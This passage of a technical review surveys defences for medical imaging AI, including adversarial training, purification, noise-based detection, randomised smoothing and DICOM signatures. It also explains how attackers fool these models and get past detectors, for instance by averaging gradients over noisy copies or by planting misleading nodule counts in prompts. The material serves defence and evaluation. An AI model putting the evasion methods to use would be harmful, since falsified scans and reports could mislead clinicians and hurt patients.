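| MedGemma, no defence | 85.9% | 74.1% | 72.3% |

TeCoA lost less than a point under the first attack, while MedGemma lost almost 12. But MedGemma was still right about twice as often as any of the defended models. LLaVA-1.5 is so inaccurate on X-rays to begin with that an attack could lower its accuracy only a little. These results therefore don't show how much encoder training would help a competent medical model. Testing it on one would have been more useful.

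On ordinary photographs, where LLaVA-1.5 is more capable, the defences helped more. Under the per-pixel attack, the undefended model scored 42.8% and the defended models scored between 50.7% and 53.9%. But under the other attack, the undefended model scored 53.9%, higher than all three defended models.

That result reveals a problem with the attack. Banerjee and Saifuddin set the overall limit to the size of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full 4/255. The overall limit therefore allows every perturbation that the per-pixel limit allows, so the best attack under the overall limit must do at least as much damage. PGD did 11 points less damage to the undefended model under the overall limit, so it missed much worse perturbations. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and here the bound was loose.

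Banerjee and Saifuddin are mainly concerned that the defences protect the recognition of objects better than relations, such as which side an object is on. A model writing a radiology report could then mention a nodule but place it in the wrong lung. The X-ray evidence is mixed. With SLADE, the per-pixel attack lowered scores by 8.4 points on questions about location and shape and by 3.9 on questions about whether something was present. With TeCoA, both scores fell by about one point, and with FARE, scores fell more on the questions about presence.

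### Frequency-domain training on CT volumes

Hanif and colleagues developed their frequency attack, which compresses a scan in the way that most harms the segmentation, partly to train models against it. Their training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}}(M(X), Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}}(M(X'), Y) + \lVert D(M(X)) - D(M(X')) \rVert_1.$$

Here $X$ is a clean volume, $X'$ the attacked version, $Y$ the correct segmentation and $M$ the model. The first two terms penalise segmentation errors on each volume. In the third, $D$ is the discrete cosine transform of the model's output, and the term penalises differences in frequency content between the outputs for the two volumes.

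The study tested two models, UNETR and UNETR++, on abdominal CT, with 18 scans for training and 12 for testing. The table gives Dice scores, with a PGD budget of 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model and training | Clean | PGD | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR, ordinary | 74.3 | 62.7 | 32.2 |
| UNETR, trained on PGD | 73.5 | 65.5 | 42.5 |
| UNETR, trained on the frequency attack | 75.7 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
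| UNETR++, ordinary | 84.7 | 77.5 | 45.3 |
| UNETR++, trained on PGD | 75.4 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
| UNETR++, trained on the frequency attack | 82.7 | 70.6 | 78.2 |

Frequency training raised the Dice score under the frequency attack by more than 30 points in both models, with little or no loss on clean scans. Hanif and colleagues conclude that it protects against both kinds of attack, but compared with ordinary training, it raised UNETR's score under PGD by only three points and lowered UNETR++'s. Training on PGD also lowered UNETR++'s score under PGD. This seems to reflect a general loss of accuracy, since the model's clean score fell by nine points too. The ordinary models were the versions their developers had published, so the retrained ones may simply have been trained less carefully.

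The third part of the loss contributed little on CT. Adding it raised UNETR++'s score under the frequency attack from 76.5 to 78.2 and left UNETR's unchanged.

Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later used the frequency attack on more models and datasets but did not compare defences. No later work seems to have applied frequency training to a model that generates text from CT scans.

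### The cost for a CT volume

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, about as much computation as one ordinary training update. With ten attack steps and one update per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as long. If an encoder normally takes 22 hours to train, adversarial training would take 242 hours, or about ten days, on the same hardware. Training with five steps would take five and a half days but would train the model against a weaker attack.

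Attacks added much less training time than this for Pramana and colleagues. On 16 H200 GPUs, training took 192 hours per image type with attacks and 144 hours without, an increase of a third. They used five attack steps and attacked only half of the batches in the first stage, but by the same arithmetic that stage should still have taken 3.5 times as long. The increase may have been smaller partly because a model spends much of its reinforcement learning time writing sample answers, and the attack doesn't repeat that work.

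Memory may be the harder limit. In the reinforcement stage, attacks on single images raised memory use from 121 to 138 GB per GPU, 96.5% of what was available. The segmentation models in Malik and colleagues' experiments processed cubes of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, an eighth of NV-Reason-CT's input. Researchers could save memory by attacking one such cube at a time, but the model would then not learn to resist a perturbation in one part of the chest that changes a finding in another.

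Balli and colleagues' adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly on a phantom, but a chest report covers far more than one kind of object. As the fatty liver example showed, the training would need smaller perturbation budgets for some organs. Combining it with ORGANIC-3D's evidence-dependent training might also keep the model from becoming insensitive to real changes.

### Training for ordinary variation and misleading text

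Some researchers try to build in robustness earlier, when a model learns general features from large collections of images and text. In *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026) trained a model to fill in hidden parts of images and captions. They also perturbed the inputs and rewarded representations that stayed the same across scanners, hospitals and reporting styles. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, accuracy with perturbed inputs rose from 69.1% to 75.6%.

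The perturbations here come from ordinary variation between hospitals rather than from an attacker. The evidence that pre-training also helps against attacks on CT volumes comes from SAM-Med3D and covers only transfer attacks.

Attackers can also target the pre-training data. In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated this by corrupting up to 30% of a radiology dataset before training CLIP on it. They perturbed images with PGD, or had a language model change up to five words of a caption to reverse a finding or replace the body part named. Corrupting 5% or 10% of the data could improve results on later tasks, perhaps by preventing overfitting, but corrupting more made them worse.

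Their remedy, RAN, is for users who can't inspect the pre-training data or retrain the model. It adds a small network on top of the model's features and trains it to make the features less redundant, keep them close to the originals and move them away from the centres of the wrong classes. They designed it for chest X-ray classification and for medical questions with a fixed set of answers. A CT report generator has no fixed set of answers, so the step that moves features away from the wrong classes would need replacing.

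Models need separate training to resist misleading text. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) describes a medical VLM with a second version, Aloe-Vision-AR, that was also trained on questions containing misleading cues or pressure to agree with the user. This version outperformed the standard one when such cues were present and scored nearly the same on ordinary benchmarks. The extra training used FracAtlas, a collection of bone X-rays, but the benefit carried over to other specialties and image types. Similar training might teach CT-CHAT not to rely on a nodule count in its prompt that contradicts the scan. The training examples would have to include false counts, because if every count were correct, the model could use them without learning to check the scan.

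### Removing the perturbation

Purification cleans the scan before the model processes it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the attacked image $x'$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\; x' + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ sets how much of the original remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise and, with luck, the perturbation too.

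The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the scan's content. On NV-Reason-CT's scale, where one unit is 1000 HU, setting $a_t$ to 0.99 would add noise with a standard deviation of 100 HU, about six times the 16 HU budget of a typical attack. A solid lung nodule, which differs from the surrounding lung by some 800 HU, should remain visible, but a small liver tumour that differs from the liver by 30 HU might not. The diffusion model would then replace the tumour with whatever is most typical of its training scans, probably healthy liver. Purification could therefore cause the omission it was meant to prevent, so at least the radiologist should always have the original scan.

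Few studies have tested purification on medical images. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) mentions one in which researchers used DiffPure on images of tissue with metastatic cancer. There seem to be no such studies on CT volumes.

Simpler cleaning methods have done poorly. Ghosh and colleagues tested their background attack, MedFocusLeak, on VLMs protected by added Gaussian noise or by ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image. The attack still scored about 0.51 on Qwen-VL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 on undefended CT slices. These figures suggest that the defences weakened the attack but were far from stopping it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two sets of scores may come from different mixes of images.

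### Detecting attacked inputs

Software can try to detect an attacked scan and send it to a radiologist without an AI draft, instead of repairing it. In an early study, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), detectors that examined a model's internal features separated attacked retinal photographs from clean ones almost perfectly. One had an AUC of 100% against all four attacks tested, and detectors trained on one attack also recognised the others.

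Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method that needs no training. It adds weak random noise to the image and checks how much the model's output changes. A clean image should give nearly the same output, but noise can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation, which sends the output back towards the correct class. If $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of disease, the software flags the image when

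$$|\,p(x+\eta) - p(x)\,| > 2s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference on clean images. It repeats the noise eight times and uses the median, so checking an image takes nine runs of the model instead of one.

The test covered chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three classifiers and four attacks, including PGD. On average, the method caught 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska left out attacks that did not change the diagnosis, which is reasonable because those do no harm.

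More seriously, each attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. The attacked images were therefore only just over the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back. An attacker who ran a few more steps might get an image far enough over the boundary to stay there. Gradual changes in brightness across an image, like those made by the frequency attack, might also survive noise that differs from pixel to pixel.

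At a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, if one scan in 10,000 has been attacked, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The method could still be useful after a known break-in, when a larger share of the scans may be affected.

For CT reports, software could compare the findings in a report on the original scan with those in a report on a noisy copy. But generators that sample their words can report different findings on the same scan without any attack. The threshold for flagging a scan would have to allow for this, probably with a separate value for each finding.

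### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a detector can optimise a loss with two parts, one for misleading the model and one for keeping the detector's score low. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the scan and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. Hospitals can't count on keeping a defence secret, since suppliers describe their products and staff change jobs, so a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence only measures how well it handles easier attacks.

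Some defences look strong only because they make the attacker's gradient useless. Rounding the input, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets stuck even though harmful perturbations still exist. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) cites earlier work showing that many defences gave a false sense of security for this reason. An attacker can often get around such a defence by using a smooth approximation of the step that blocks the gradient.

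The diffusion purification defence DiffPure held up well when its developers tested it against strong attacks that took the defence into account. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that unstable gradients, high memory use and the randomness of the diffusion steps had hampered those attacks. It describes an attack designed to overcome these problems, which succeeded against diffusion-based purification.

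Of the medical defences, *Medical Aegis* (2021) addresses informed attackers most thoroughly. The paper observes that the features of medical images are so easy to manipulate that an attacker can cause a wrong diagnosis and imitate clean features at the same time, which defeats a detector based on those features. Its defence combines a detector that uses all layers of the network with a component that makes the features harder to manipulate. The paper reports success against informed attackers on two medical image datasets. The table compares the other studies.

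| Defence | Tested by | Did the attacker take the defence into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a medical VLM | Pramana and colleagues | Partly; PGD on the image, but no attack aimed at the written reasoning |
| Adversarial training of the encoder | Banerjee and Saifuddin | Partly; PGD on the visual tokens, but not on the answer |
| Frequency-domain training | Hanif and colleagues | Yes, for PGD and the frequency attack at the strengths used in training |
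| Pre-training for ordinary variation | Filvantorkaman and Piri | No attacker |
| Added noise and ComDefend | Ghosh and colleagues | Apparently not |
| Detection by added noise | Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | No |

Running PGD on the finished model is a reasonable first test of adversarial training, because the defence is in the model's parameters and the gradient reflects it. Stronger tests would use more steps, larger perturbation budgets and types of attack the model had not trained on. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only PGD on images because they lacked computing power.

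The noise detector has the clearest gap in testing. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create, and they list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. This is a conjecture, because they didn't try to create one.

Chen and colleagues' repair layer, Xu and colleagues' noise correction, and CLarGen's classifier were also not tested against informed attackers.

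### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence avoids the need to guess which attack comes next. It comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size, found by any method, can change the output. Randomised smoothing is the version that works for large models. The software adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the scan, runs the model on each and takes a vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the winning answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

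$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result of the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

In randomized smoothing, the vote on a report has to be on a yes-or-no question, because two long reports are hardly ever identical. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a classifier to sort the model's outputs into categories, and its proof allows for a limited rate of classifier errors. The paper tests the method against attacks that try to make VLMs ignore their safety rules. In radiology, the classifier could be RadBERT, with a separate vote on each of the 18 abnormalities.

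The guarantee is disappointingly small for a CT volume. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 HU and 99% of the noisy copies lead to a report with a nodule, then with only two possible answers, $R$ is 50 × 2.33, or about 116 HU. This limit applies to the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. Changing each of NV-Reason-CT's 7.1 million voxels by 16 HU gives an L2 norm of about 42,600 HU, some 370 times the limit. To cover that attack with the same 99% agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation of over 18,000 HU, nine times the full range of the input.

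The guarantee is more useful for local changes. A 6 mm nodule fills about 14 voxels of NV-Reason-CT's input, and the 116 HU guarantee covers a change of 31 HU in each of them. But an attacker who can alter the whole chest has no reason to change so few voxels.

Smoothing also multiplies the computation. If a generator takes ten seconds per report, 1,000 noisy copies take almost three hours. Seferis and colleagues calculate that smoothing can use a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples with little loss, which could cut this to minutes. Smoothing reduces accuracy too, because the model has to work on noisy scans. The review *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which adjusts a medical VLM's text prompts so that the model stays accurate under Gaussian noise without computationally intensive retraining.

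Pramana and colleagues included smoothing in the design of SafeMed-R1 but published no certified results, and they describe using it at a realistic medical scale as an open problem. A certificate also covers only the stability of an answer, so smoothing will certify a report that omits a nodule if the generator misses it in every noisy copy.

### Digital signatures

The methods above are all meant for altered scans that reach the model. A digital signature lets software reject an altered scan before the report generator runs. The scanner computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The software then recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. Changing a single voxel by 1 HU changes the hash, so the check fails whether the attacker has inserted a tumour or added a faint perturbation.

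Unlike defences inside the model, digitally signing scans doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and knowing exactly how it works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the secret key. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a place for signatures, but that doesn't mean that institutions use them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that over 90% of healthcare institutions have digital image archives and that many of these lack modern security features.

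A digital signature protects a scan only against changes made after signing. In Mirsky and colleagues' hospital experiment, the hidden device sat between the scanner's workstation and the archive. A signature made inside the scanner would have exposed any change by that device, but a signature added by the archive would have certified the altered scan as genuine. Malware on the scanner could change the images before signing, and anyone who stole the secret key could sign altered scans.

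Legitimate processing also breaks signatures, because removing a patient's name, compressing a file or resampling it to 2 mm voxels changes the hash. The generator's software therefore has to check the signature on the original file before preparing it. Any system that alters a scan before it reaches the generator has to check the old signature and add its own, so each of these systems holds a key that an attacker could steal.

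Signing a scan also leaves the text unprotected. An attacker could still change the nodule measurements in the prompt or edit the finished report, unless the hospital signs those as well. Signatures on past reports would stop someone from altering entries in a retrieval database, but not from adding a false report through an account with permission to sign. No published experiment seems to have measured how many attacks on a CT report generator signatures would block, or how often the checks would reject genuine scans.
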